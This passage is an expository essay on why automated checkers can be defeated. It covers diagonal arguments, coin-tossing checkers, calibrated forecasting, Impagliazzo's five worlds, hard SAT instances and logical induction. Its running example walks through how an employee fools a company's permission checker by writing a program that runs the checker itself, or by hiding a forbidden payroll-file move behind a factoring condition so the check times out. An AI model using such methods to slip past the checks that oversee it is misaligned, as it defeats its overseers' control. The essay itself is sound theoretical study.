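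These figures exclude programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods could not determine, and some of those might break the rule very late. The rates also depend on drawing instructions uniformly at random, which is not how people write programs. Still, the results differ greatly from those of the first experiment. A short test catches nearly every violation that arises by accident, but an employee can defeat it with a few hundred characters of code.

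Longer tests do not remove every error, even on random programs. A second rule in the study required a program to publish the same output whichever of two secret values it received. The test compared the two outputs after a fixed number of steps. With 64 steps or more, it wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length, and the rate did not fall as the test grew to 4,096 steps. Nearly all of the wrongly refused programs publish the same endless sequence for both secret values, but at different speeds. One run is always ahead of the other when the test stops, so the outputs look different.

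### Whether self-reference makes the inputs artificial

The inputs the theorem describes may never come up in normal use, since an ordinary file-moving program does not contain a copy of the company's checker. The random programs also suggest that such inputs are not typical. But an employee who has the checker's code and enough computation to run it can write a program that defeats it. Keeping the code secret would make this harder, because he would have to work out the checker's behaviour from its verdicts.

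The company might instead refuse any program that contains the checker's text. The employee can rewrite the copy so that it looks different but computes the same thing, and no general method can tell whether two programs compute the same thing. In any case, the new filter becomes part of the checker, and the theorem applies to the two together. To escape the theorem, the company has to accept some abstentions or errors, spend the time on the full test run, or restrict what staff can write. For example, a request form with ten kinds of file move and no loops cannot express a program that runs the checker. In a full programming language, programs that don't refer to the checker can also be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle's program, which breaks the rule if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, passed every test of up to a million steps, and nobody knows whether it is safe.

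The diagonal argument doesn't show that satisfiability (SAT) solvers, such as the company's original checker, must be slow on some inputs. The argument needs a short text that describes a long computation. A logical formula can also describe a computation, but the known ways of writing T steps as a formula use at least T symbols, so a checker has taken at least T steps by the time it has read the formula. Whether SAT solvers must be slow on some inputs is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

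### Checkers that toss coins

The employee's program works because it can find out exactly what the checker will answer. If the checker tosses coins, the program's run of it and the company's run may give different verdicts. Suppose the checker allows this program with probability q, and the program makes its own independent tosses when it runs the checker. It then opens the drive with probability q. The company's verdict fits what the program does when one run says "allow" and the other "refuse", which has probability

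2 × q × (1 − q).

This is never more than a half, so the coins raise the checker's success rate on this program from zero to, at best, that of a guess. (The coin-tossing checker in Pérez-Acle's experiment did not manage even that, presumably because he fixed the random seeds in advance and the program could reproduce the tosses.)

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a related result for a weaker standard than accuracy. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". Their program repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text to find out whether it answers "halts" more or less than half the time. The program runs forever if the answer is more, and halts if it is less. If the system answers "halts" 70% of the time, the program halts at most 1% of the time,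 far below the 45% that calibration requires. If the system answers "halts" 30% of the time, the program halts at least 99% of the time, far above the permitted 55%. At exactly 50%, the program usually never finishes comparing, so it seldom halts. A calibrated system must therefore never answer "halts" on this program, even though the program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

The theorem states that the system must always abstain on this program, but the proof shows slightly less. A system that answered "does not halt" with probability 0.2 and otherwise abstained would still meet the definition, because the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2. The proof still shows that the system can never answer "halts", even though that answer is almost certainly correct.

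Pérez-Acle shows that, without a time limit, tossing coins does not help a checker judge deterministic programs. Suppose a random checker is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program. One can run it on every possible sequence of tosses of length one, then two, and so on, and record what share of the sequences leads to each verdict. Eventually one verdict's share passes one half, and that verdict must be the right one. This gives a deterministic checker that is always right, which Turing's argument rules out. However, thirty tosses already have about a billion possible sequences, so the conversion is too slow to show anything useful about speed. Nobody has proved that a random checker with a small chance of error must use most of the budget on some deterministic program, although most complexity theorists would expect no dramatic savings.

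### Forecasts that survive an adversary

Coin flips are far more useful to a weather forecaster, who gives probabilities and is judged over many days. In forecasting, a forecaster is calibrated if the long-run frequencies match her forecasts. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. (Panigrahy and Sharan's condition applies to each program separately.) David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic method can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes the sequence that defeats any such method, with rain on every day when the forecast is below 50% and no rain on every other day. Forecasts below 50% are then always too low and the rest are always too high, each by at least 50 percentage points, so the errors within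 either group never average out.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a general formula for learning from experience. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives a short proof that no computable method can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. For any computable method, we can build a sequence by computing the method's forecast each day and choosing an outcome it gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it. A second forecaster that runs the first and reverses its forecasts predicts the sequence perfectly. It needs only a little more time than the first, just as the employee's program needs slightly more time than the checker it defeats.

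Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who picks her forecasts partly at random can stay calibrated whatever the weather. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. The forecaster uses a fixed scale, such as 0%, 10%, 20%. For each forecast on the scale, she records how many more rainy days there have been than the forecast implied. If that difference is zero for some forecast, she uses it. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has had too much rain and the higher too little, and picks between them at random, favouring the one with the smaller error.

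Suppose it has rained on 60 of the 100 days when the forecast was 40%, which is 20 too many, and on 40 of the 100 days when it was 50%, which is 10 too few. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If we score her record by the sum of the squared errors, these two forecasts contribute 400 + 100 = 500. The expected increase in the sum is about 1.6 whether or not it rains, so an adversary who controls the weather gains almost nothing from either choice. But if he could see the forecast before choosing, he would send rain after 40% and sunshine after 50%, and the expected increase would be about 15. The method therefore protects her only if the weather is settled before anyone sees her draw. A program that runs its own checker has the same advantage as an adversary who has seen the draw.

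The spacing between forecasts also limits the protection. When forecasts are ten points apart, a variant of the method brings the expected average error down to 5 points in the long run. V'yugin proves that an adversary who knows only the forecaster's probabilities can repeatedly push the average error back up to at least a quarter of the spacing (2.5 points here), so the forecaster needs a finer spacing to do better.

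The forecaster doesn't even need randomness if her judges treat nearby forecasts as nearly the same. Against the sequence of Oakes and Dawid, she could alternate between a forecast of 49.9%, which is followed by rain, and one of 50.1%, which is followed by sunshine. Scored separately, both forecasts are badly wrong, but together they average 50%, and it rains half the time. Foster and Hart prove that deterministic forecasts can always achieve this smoother kind of calibration, even when the adversary sees each forecast in advance.

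Calibration is a weak standard, though. If rain and sunshine alternate, forecasting 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who notices the pattern can do better. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) describes the negative reading of Foster and Vohra's theorem, that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can imitate an expert. Foster and Hart remark that their method doesn't really predict anything, since it only corrects the past record. The method needs very little computation, just a running count for each forecast on the scale, and its guarantee holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

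## How hard it is to find an input that defeats a reasoner

A SAT solver has no guarantee like the forecaster's. If P and NP differ, every fast solver fails on some formulas, but an adversary still has to find one, and the diagonal argument doesn't provide it. If the search took centuries, the company could treat its permission checker as reliable even though it fails on some requests.

### Professor Grouse and the five worlds

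According to a well-known story, the young Gauss's teacher told the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss answered almost at once. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) adds a sequel in which the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse has to present the answer to the class afterwards, so he needs a problem in NP, meaning one whose solutions are quick to check. Whether he can succeed depends on open questions in complexity theory, and Impagliazzo sorts the possible answers into five worlds.

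In Algorithmica, P equals NP, so Gauss can turn any fast method of checking a solution into a fast method of finding one, and Grouse cannot stump him. The company's checker would settle every request quickly, so its default would hardly matter.

In Heuristica, hard instances exist, but finding them takes work comparable to solving them. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. Impagliazzo uses Leonid Levin's definition, under which a problem is easy on average if harder instances are rarer. For example, if a fraction 1/√T of inputs take more than T steps, someone who draws inputs at random will need about a thousand draws to find one that takes more than a million steps.

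This would only partly reassure the company, because the checker has an hour for each request, while the employee may have a month to prepare his and can reuse the same hard conditions in later requests. Impagliazzo similarly argues that people who want to break a code will usually devote far more resources to it than its legitimate users routinely do.

Solving times in Heuristica can grow quickly even without Grouse. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up and two days to solve, the second has taken three days to reach and needs six more to solve. The total time triples with every problem, so ten of them take more than 160 years. In Algorithmica, the solving time would not depend on how the problem arose.

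Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Any program that generates problems together with their solutions starts from some random bits, and in Pessiland Gauss can almost always work backwards from the problem to bits that would have produced it, which give him the solution. An employee could still use problems he can't solve to hold up other people's work if the checker has a restrictive default. To exploit a permissive default, he also has to supply values that meet the conditions and lead to the forbidden result once the checker has allowed his request. Those values are the solution, which he doesn't have.

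In Minicrypt, Grouse can generate a hard problem along with its solution, so he finally defeats Gauss in front of the class. In Cryptomania, he and a favourite pupil can talk aloud in front of Gauss and agree on a problem that they both know the answer to but Gauss still can't solve. The same ability lets strangers set up a private code over an open line. An employee working alone doesn't benefit from this ability, so Minicrypt is as bad for the checker as Cryptomania.

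Nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's five worlds is ours. In Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds*, Impagliazzo finds it "a little depressing" that researchers have eliminated none of them since making so much progress in the late 1980s. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) still treats the step from "some instances are hard" to "many instances are hard" as a central open problem. It shows that ruling out a broader version of Heuristica is equivalent to proving a particular link between two problems about measuring complexity. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a partial result about estimating the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. If every NP problem were easy on average, this estimate would be easy for every string, so an adversary could not make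 it hard by choosing the string.

### Asking a solver for its own failures

Grouse wants problems that defeat any Gauss, but an adversary usually faces one particular solver. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages are Hard on the Worst-Case*, proved that this makes his task much easier. If SAT is hard in the worst case, then for every efficient algorithm that tries to decide SAT, there is an efficient procedure that produces formulas on which the algorithm often errs. ("Efficient" has the same meaning as "fast" in the definition of P.)

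The proof is shortest for a solver that either finds a satisfying assignment or abstains, the case with which Vereshchagin (2011), in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, begins. Such a solver fails on a formula if the formula is satisfiable and the solver abstains. Consider this statement about a solver S:

"There is a satisfiable formula of length n on which S abstains."

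A proposed example consists of a formula and an assignment. Anyone can check it quickly by confirming that the assignment satisfies the formula and then running S on the formula to confirm that S abstains. Finding such an example is therefore an NP problem, and a standard translation turns it into a SAT formula F. F is satisfiable exactly when such an example exists, and any assignment that satisfies F encodes a formula on which S fails.

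The adversary now gives F to S. If the statement is true for this n, F is satisfiable. If S then abstains, it has failed on F. If S instead finds an assignment, the adversary can read off from it a shorter formula on which S fails. If SAT is hard in the worst case, S fails at infinitely many lengths, so the method works for arbitrarily long formulas. At a length where S makes no errors, F is unsatisfiable and the method yields no failing input.

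If an algorithm only answers yes or no, the adversary must also use its answers to search for an assignment, fixing one variable at a time. Take the formula from the first section, (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C). Suppose the algorithm answers that it is satisfiable, but then answers "no" both for the formula with A set to true and for the formula with A set to false. The adversary knows that at least one of these three answers is wrong, but not which. If the search never gets stuck like this, it ends with an assignment he can check. So either the yes/no algorithm behaves like S, or the adversary gets up to three formulas, at least one of which the algorithm answers incorrectly.

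Choosing one of the three candidates at random would hit an error a third of the time. Gutfreund and colleagues guarantee a sixth for algorithms that toss no coins, because they fix the output's length in advance and up to six candidates can have the same length. For algorithms that toss coins, they guarantee 3%. Their figures are deliberately rough. Vereshchagin allows the length to vary, which raises the guarantee for coin-tossing algorithms to nearly a sixth. These algorithms may err on the bad formula only slightly more than half the time, so the guarantee falls short of a third.

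Vereshchagin then doubles this to nearly a third by running the algorithm many times on each of the three formulas and picking those on which its answers vary more with higher probability. Suppose it gives the same answer 75% of the time on the first formula and 100% of the time on the other two. He picks the first with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/4 each. If the usual answer to the first is wrong, the error rate is 1/2 × 75%, or 37.5%. If the answer to one of the others is wrong, the rate is 1/4 + 1/2 × 25%, which is also 37.5%. No method can force an error rate above a half on every algorithm, since tossing a coin is right half the time. It is not known whether a half is achievable. For algorithms that must find an assignment, where guessing is little help, the failure rate can be close to 100%.

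The procedure runs in polynomial time, which theorists call efficient, but it can still be too slow to use. The formula F has to describe a whole run of S, so it is at least roughly as long as that run. Suppose S takes n² steps on a formula of length n. For n = 1,000, F then has about a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, and running S on it takes 10¹² steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. If S takes n³ steps, the same attack takes about 30 billion years. The assumption that SAT is hard is also far from proved. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that nobody can yet rule out even a method that solves SAT in n² steps.

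The formulas depend on the algorithm because the procedure that generates them runs it. A request that an employee has prepared for one solver may be easy for another. The result therefore leaves open whether one efficient source can produce formulas that are hard for all efficient algorithms, which is what cryptography needs. It does rule out a world that Gutfreund and colleagues call Super-Heuristica, where SAT is hard in the worst case but a single method does well on every population of formulas that an efficient program could generate. Even in Heuristica, each population may need its own heuristic.

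A single generator can produce formulas on which every efficient algorithm sometimes errs, if it runs for slightly longer than any fixed power of n. Gutfreund and colleagues describe one that picks a short program at random, runs it, and outputs whatever it prints as a formula. For every efficient algorithm, some program produces formulas that defeat it, and the programs the generator chooses from eventually include that one. The share of formulas on which each algorithm errs shrinks as the formulas get longer, but it can be made to shrink as slowly as one likes.

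Keeping the solver's code secret offers limited protection. Gutfreund and colleagues use the code to write F, but they report that Albert Atserias showed how to find formulas on which a solver fails, when the solver is a small circuit, just by submitting queries and reading the answers.

Grouse would still complain that when S abstains on F, he has a formula that defeats S but no solution to show the class. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, solved this problem for solvers that search for assignments. They changed the statement so that one failure makes the formulas for all greater lengths satisfiable. This continues until either the solver solves one of them, which reveals a formula it failed on together with its solution, or the formulas become long enough for the procedure to build a solution from the shorter ones. They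 also obtained a generator of solved formulas that defeat every search algorithm with a given time limit, provided that the generator may run longer than that limit.

Bogdanov and colleagues admit that this is a fundamental weakness for cryptography, where legitimate users must use less computation than attackers. But someone attacking a checker writes the input, and can spend more time writing it than the checker spends reading it. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that Professor Grouse would probably be willing to work longer on a problem than Gauss would. If SAT is hard in the worst case, Grouse can therefore embarrass a Gauss with a fixed time limit, even in Heuristica.

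### Solved hard instances from one-way functions

A one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert for almost all inputs, makes it much faster to produce hard problems with known solutions. Grouse picks a random x, computes y = f(x), and asks Gauss for any input that gives y. Grouse already knows one answer, x. His procedure doesn't depend on Gauss's methods, so the same problem works against everybody.

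Multiplying large primes is the standard candidate for an operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 1,009 by 2,003 on paper to get 2,021,027, but a person who gets only the product and tries primes in order will go through 168 of them before reaching 1,009. Doubling the number of digits in the primes makes long multiplication about four times as much work but roughly squares the number of primes to try. Better factoring methods exist, but none is known to be efficient on an ordinary computer.

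A SAT formula for factoring has a variable for each binary digit of the two unknown factors and for each intermediate digit of their long multiplication. The formula's brackets encode the rules for adding and carrying, and require the last row to equal the given product. Any assignment that satisfies the formula gives the factors. *Hard instance generation for SAT* gives a compact translation with 5,600 variables for a product of two 50-bit primes and 63,000 for a product of two 256-bit primes. The number of variables alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The smaller formula has far too many assignments for blind search, but a program that tried every 50-bit factor at a billion a second would finish in about 13 days.

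This gives the employee the interlocking conditions he needed to delay a SAT solver. He asks to move the payroll file to the open drive if the folder's two reference numbers are both greater than 1 and multiply to a number N. He knows which two numbers meet this condition because he chose them before multiplying, but the checker has to factor N to find the harmful case. If it can't finish within the hour and has a permissive default, it allows the request, and he fills in the two numbers. He can also make a harmless request that is hard to check. *Hard instance generation for SAT* notes that excluding the only solution gives an unsatisfiable formula, and a checker with a restrictive default would refuse that request unless it could prove that no solution remains.

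A formula built around a hidden solution can still be easy to solve. The obvious way to build one is to choose an assignment, generate random brackets, and keep only those the assignment satisfies. According to *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions*, with three variables per bracket this method favours formulas with many solutions clustered around the chosen one, and in experiments they were much easier to solve than satisfiable formulas drawn at random.

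Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Impagliazzo warned in 1995 that people believed it was hard because twenty years of research had produced no good method, and that a quantum computer could factor efficiently. Other problems assumed to be hard have the same weakness. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos produced and Anthropic published in July 2026. One attacks a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other improves on known attacks against a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the real one. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* raises the possibility that any mathematical structure that lets strangers agree on a secret in public also lets an eavesdropper find it. In that case the world would be Minicrypt, and the employee's attack would still work with some other one-way function.

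One-way functions do not have to come from number theory, so a fast factoring algorithm would not settle whether they exist. In *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices*, Ilango, Ren and Santhanam (2021) proved that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficient program generates strings whose Kolmogorov complexity is hard to approximate. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, with no limit on running time.

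### Formulas that defeat particular methods

An adversary who doesn't need to know the answer can use random formulas. In random 3-SAT, each bracket contains three variables picked at random, and each variable has "not" in front of it with probability one half. Difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of brackets to variables. At low ratios, a formula has many solutions and a solver soon finds one. At very high ratios, almost every formula is unsatisfiable and contradictions appear early in the search. Formulas with ratios in between are the hardest for solvers that search by splitting, because a branch can go a long way before it fails.

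A short calculation gives an upper limit for the ratio at which solutions disappear. A given assignment makes a bracket false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies m brackets with probability (7/8)ᵐ. With n variables, the expected number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ,

which falls below 1 when m is more than about 5.19 times n. In fact the change comes at a ratio of about 4.27. With 100 variables and 427 brackets, the expected number of solutions is still more than 200,000, but only about half of the formulas have any, because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions raise the average. The figure of 4.27 comes from experiments and from methods of statistical physics, and nobody has proved it exactly.

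Like Grouse in Pessiland, someone who generates a formula near this ratio probably can't solve it either. Proofs that random formulas are hard apply to particular methods. Sokolov (2023), in *Random (log n)-CNF are Hard for Cutting Planes (Again)*, proves that the cutting-planes method, which reasons with inequalities between whole numbers, needs exponentially long proofs to show that certain random formulas are unsatisfiable. The brackets in these formulas lengthen slowly as the number of variables grows, and there are enough brackets to make the formulas almost certainly unsatisfiable.

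Pigeonhole formulas are hard for a different method, although a child can see the answer. One such formula encodes the claim that eleven pigeons sit in ten holes with no two in the same hole. With one variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, it has 110 variables and 561 brackets: 11 requiring each pigeon to have a hole, and 550 preventing two pigeons from sharing one. Resolution is a method of proof with one rule, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof that a pigeonhole formula is unsatisfiable grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Standard SAT solvers, which split on variables and learn from contradictions, implicitly build a resolution proof whenever they find that a formula is unsatisfiable, so Haken's bound applies to them too.

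Cutting planes easily proves that eleven pigeons can't fit in ten holes with at most one per hole. The conditions for the pigeons add up to at least eleven occupied places, and those for the holes add up to at most ten. A company could therefore defend its checker against pigeonhole formulas by adding a counting method. A pigeonhole formula has no solutions, so the employee can't hide a harmful case in one, but he can use one to make a checker without the counting method time out on a harmless request.

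Formulas with a hidden solution can also target one method, such as PPSZ, a randomised algorithm that goes through the variables in random order. It sets a variable to its forced value if a limited check reveals one, and guesses otherwise. *Tighter Hard Instances for PPSZ* (2016) describes it as the best known randomised algorithm for formulas with a fixed number of variables per bracket, and constructs formulas that defeat it, each with exactly one solution. On these formulas, one run succeeds with a chance of roughly 2⁻ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of variables and c approaches 1, the value for guessing all n values at once, as the brackets get longer.

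### Solvers in practice

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow objected in 2024, on Computational Complexity, that the five worlds don't describe what computers can actually do. Solvers handle many NP problems that come up in practice, which looks like Heuristica, yet cryptography remains secure, which looks like Cryptomania. Impagliazzo's definitions don't allow both, because Heuristica requires NP problems to be easy on average for every population that an efficient program can generate, and products of large random primes are such a population. Fortnow suggested that theorists need a new world, perhaps called "Practica", but didn't know how to define it. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, he wrote that advances in AI and other computing had brought most of the benefits of P = NP while codes remained unbreakable.

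SAT researchers had told Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones somebody designed to be hard. A reader of his 2024 post suggested that this is because of how people write solvers and formulas. Small formulas that defeat solvers are easy to write, the reader said, but solver programmers ignore them because they don't occur in industrial problems, and people with real problems to solve avoid such patterns in their formulas. Both groups want the solver to succeed. Another reader cautioned that solvers often fail in practice too, but that researchers seldom publish the failures.

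Fortnow's objection is convincing for typical inputs, and it gives the company good reason to use a SAT solver for requests from staff who want quick answers. But the employee with the payroll file is no longer cooperating, and the five worlds describe his options reasonably well. The cryptography that still works in Fortnow's account is the best available evidence that he can produce hard instances along with their solutions, using little computation.

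### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

One can also ask whether a reasoner's designers could have built a better one. Machine-learning researchers face this question with classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. A very slight change to an input, such as adjusting a few pixels of a picture, can often make a classifier give the wrong label. A robust classifier would still give the right label after any such change.

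Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) argue in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that the obstacle to learning a robust classifier is probably computation rather than a shortage of data. They prove that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples contain enough information to find one, though the search may take exponential time. They also construct a task where a simple rule, a weighted sum of the input's features, is easy to learn and classifies ordinary inputs well. Some classifier for this task withstands even large changes to the input, but no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages can learn one that withstands even small changes. Such algorithms are common, but the result does not cover every learning method.

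In a toy example, every picture carries its label twice, once as a faint, plain mark in the corner and once in code, as a strong pattern spread over the whole picture. A learner soon finds the mark and uses it to classify ordinary pictures perfectly. An adversary can change the mark by altering a few pixels. The coded label survives, and someone with the key could still read it, but a learner without the key would have to break the code.

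A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), replaced the restriction on learning methods with a standard cryptographic assumption. Their new task has a robust classifier that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but learning that classifier is infeasible. Both papers use tasks designed to be hard, so they leave open whether recognising ordinary pictures is hard in the same way. Fortnow's doubts about the five worlds also apply here.

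Computational limits can also protect a classifier, because the adversary has to find the small change that fools it. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) starts from any task with a classifier that rarely errs on ordinary inputs but can often be made to err by altering a few of an input's components. It constructs a related task and classifier for which an adversary with limited computation can do almost no damage, while one with unlimited computation can do nearly as much as before. Digital signatures show why this is possible. If genuine inputs carry a signature, an adversary who alters an input has to forge a new signature, which exists but is infeasible to find. The paper also proves a converse, that any substantial protection of this kind requires computationally hard problems in NP, so in Algorithmica the adversary would find the harmful changes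 quickly.

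## Exploiting uncertain beliefs about logic

When the permission checker can't determine in time whether a request is harmful, it could output a probability of harm instead of "don't know". The company might then allow every request whose probability of harm is below 2%. An adversary could exploit this by looking for statements to which the checker assigns badly wrong probabilities, or by trying to push the probability of harm it assigns to his own request below 2%.

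### The betting argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with an argument about bets. Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent that gives a statement probability p will buy or sell such a ticket for p dollars.
2. An agent is irrational if somebody can choose a set of these trades on which it loses money in every possible case.
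3. The possible cases are all the cases that logic permits.

Philosophers call a set of trades that guarantees someone a loss a Dutch book. Suppose an agent gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. A bookmaker sells it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

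Suppose an agent assigns 90% probability to a theorem it hasn't proved. A bettor who has a proof buys a ticket from the agent for 90 cents that pays $1 if the theorem is true. A theorem is true in every logically possible case, so the agent is certain to lose 10 cents and is therefore irrational according to the Dutch book argument. To avoid such losses, the agent would have to assign probability 1 to every theorem, which requires logical omniscience.

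An ordinary bet suggests that this verdict is too harsh. Suppose a coin has landed under a cup, and a bettor peeks and sees heads. He buys a ticket on heads for 50 cents and is certain to win, but the seller's 50% was reasonable given what she knew. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind if he knows a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. The bookmaker in the rain example, however, worked out his trades from the agent's own two prices, and the agent could have done the same.

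The comparison with the coin is imperfect because an agent can in principle find a proof just by thinking, whereas no amount of thinking would have told the seller how the coin landed. This difference matters when the proof is short. An agent that sells tickets on "17 × 23 = 391" for 90 cents is careless. But if the shortest route to the answer takes 2⁶⁰ steps, the agent had no more chance of finding it than the seller had of seeing through the cup. The weak premise is therefore that the possible cases are exactly those logic permits. Losing to someone with a proof shows that the agent knows less than that person, but it shows irrationality only if the agent could have found the proof with the computation it had.

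The premise about buying and selling is also doubtful when the other trader may know more. If a stranger is eager to buy tickets on an obscure theorem, a sensible agent would treat that as evidence that the theorem is true, and would raise its price or refuse to trade. The permission checker has less freedom because it has to respond to every request.

If an adversary with unlimited knowledge picks the questions, an agent that can't work out the answers has little to gain from estimating them. Suppose we score a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A method with a better worst-case score would have to put every forecast on the correct side of 50%, so rounding its forecasts would give exact answers. A method that can't solve the problem exactly therefore can't have a better worst-case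 score than always answering 50%. MacFie (2017) calls this result trivial in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*. He prefers to judge forecasts by their average score over a fixed population of questions, which no adversary picks.

An adversary with limited computation lies between these extremes. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Eells and the philosopher Ian Hacking both called for a weaker condition than avoiding every Dutch book. Hacking also proposed in 1967 that when one statement entails another, an agent need not consider the second at least as probable as the first until someone has proved the entailment. His proposal doesn't specify what probabilities the agent should give before then.

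### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues require a reasoner to withstand only betting strategies that an efficient program can carry out. Every day, their reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic. This price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and the reasoner must buy and sell bets on the sentence at that price. A slow deductive process also publishes more theorems each day, as a community of mathematicians might by submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

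A trader is a strategy for buying and selling based on the day's number and the price history. It is efficiently computable if a program can compute its trades for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Because many sentences remain open, a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all these assignments and all days, has a fixed lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

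Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on every ticket is worth $1, so the trader is $500 ahead by day 1,000 and keeps gaining. This reasoner is not a logical inductor. But a reasoner that sells a few tickets on a hard theorem for 90 cents and then corrects its price can still be a logical inductor, because the buyer's gain is limited.

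A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose somebody proves "A or B", but neither A nor B has a proof. If a ticket on A costs 20 cents and a ticket on B costs 30, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. At least one of the sentences is true, so the tickets are together worth at least $10. A logical inductor must eventually stop offering such bargains to efficient traders.

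If traders could react to prices without restriction, they could exploit sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could profit at any price by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can set that price. Foster and Hart's deterministic forecaster relied on a similar restriction, since her judges had to treat 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly the same.

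"Logical Induction" proves that a program can be a logical inductor by constructing one. The program lists all the efficiently computable traders and combines them into one trading firm, which includes more of them each day. Each trader appears in the firm once for every whole-dollar budget, and the firm scales down that copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget. The copy of trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any trader could exploit the market, its gains would grow without limit even after this scaling, and so would the firm's. Each day the program therefore searches for prices at which the firm's trades gain almost nothing, however the open sentences turn out. Such prices exist because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices.

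The criterion implies many sensible properties. For example, the price of each sentence must settle down. If a price kept falling to 40 cents and rising to 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one ticket at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time while never risking more than 40 cents. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a price of $1.

Logical inductors also learn patterns before anyone can check them. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof that it always will. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but a proof for a particular n may not appear until long after day n. A logical inductor still learns to give the nth sentence a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust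 Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit is a 7.

### What the betting criterion permits

All this holds only in the limit. A trader has to make unlimited gains to break the criterion, so the reasoner can meet it and still make any finite number of mistakes, of any size. An employee could submit a thousand harmless programs of one form and then a harmful one of the same form. If the checker's probabilities came from a logical inductor, they might be badly wrong about the last program without breaking the criterion.

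No program can compute, for every sentence, a deadline by which the mistakes must end. Suppose one could compute a day by which the price must exceed 99 cents if the sentence is a theorem, and likewise for 99.9 cents, 99.99 cents and so on. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its price stays below some level short of $1, so the price eventually misses a deadline. This procedure would decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, which no program can do.

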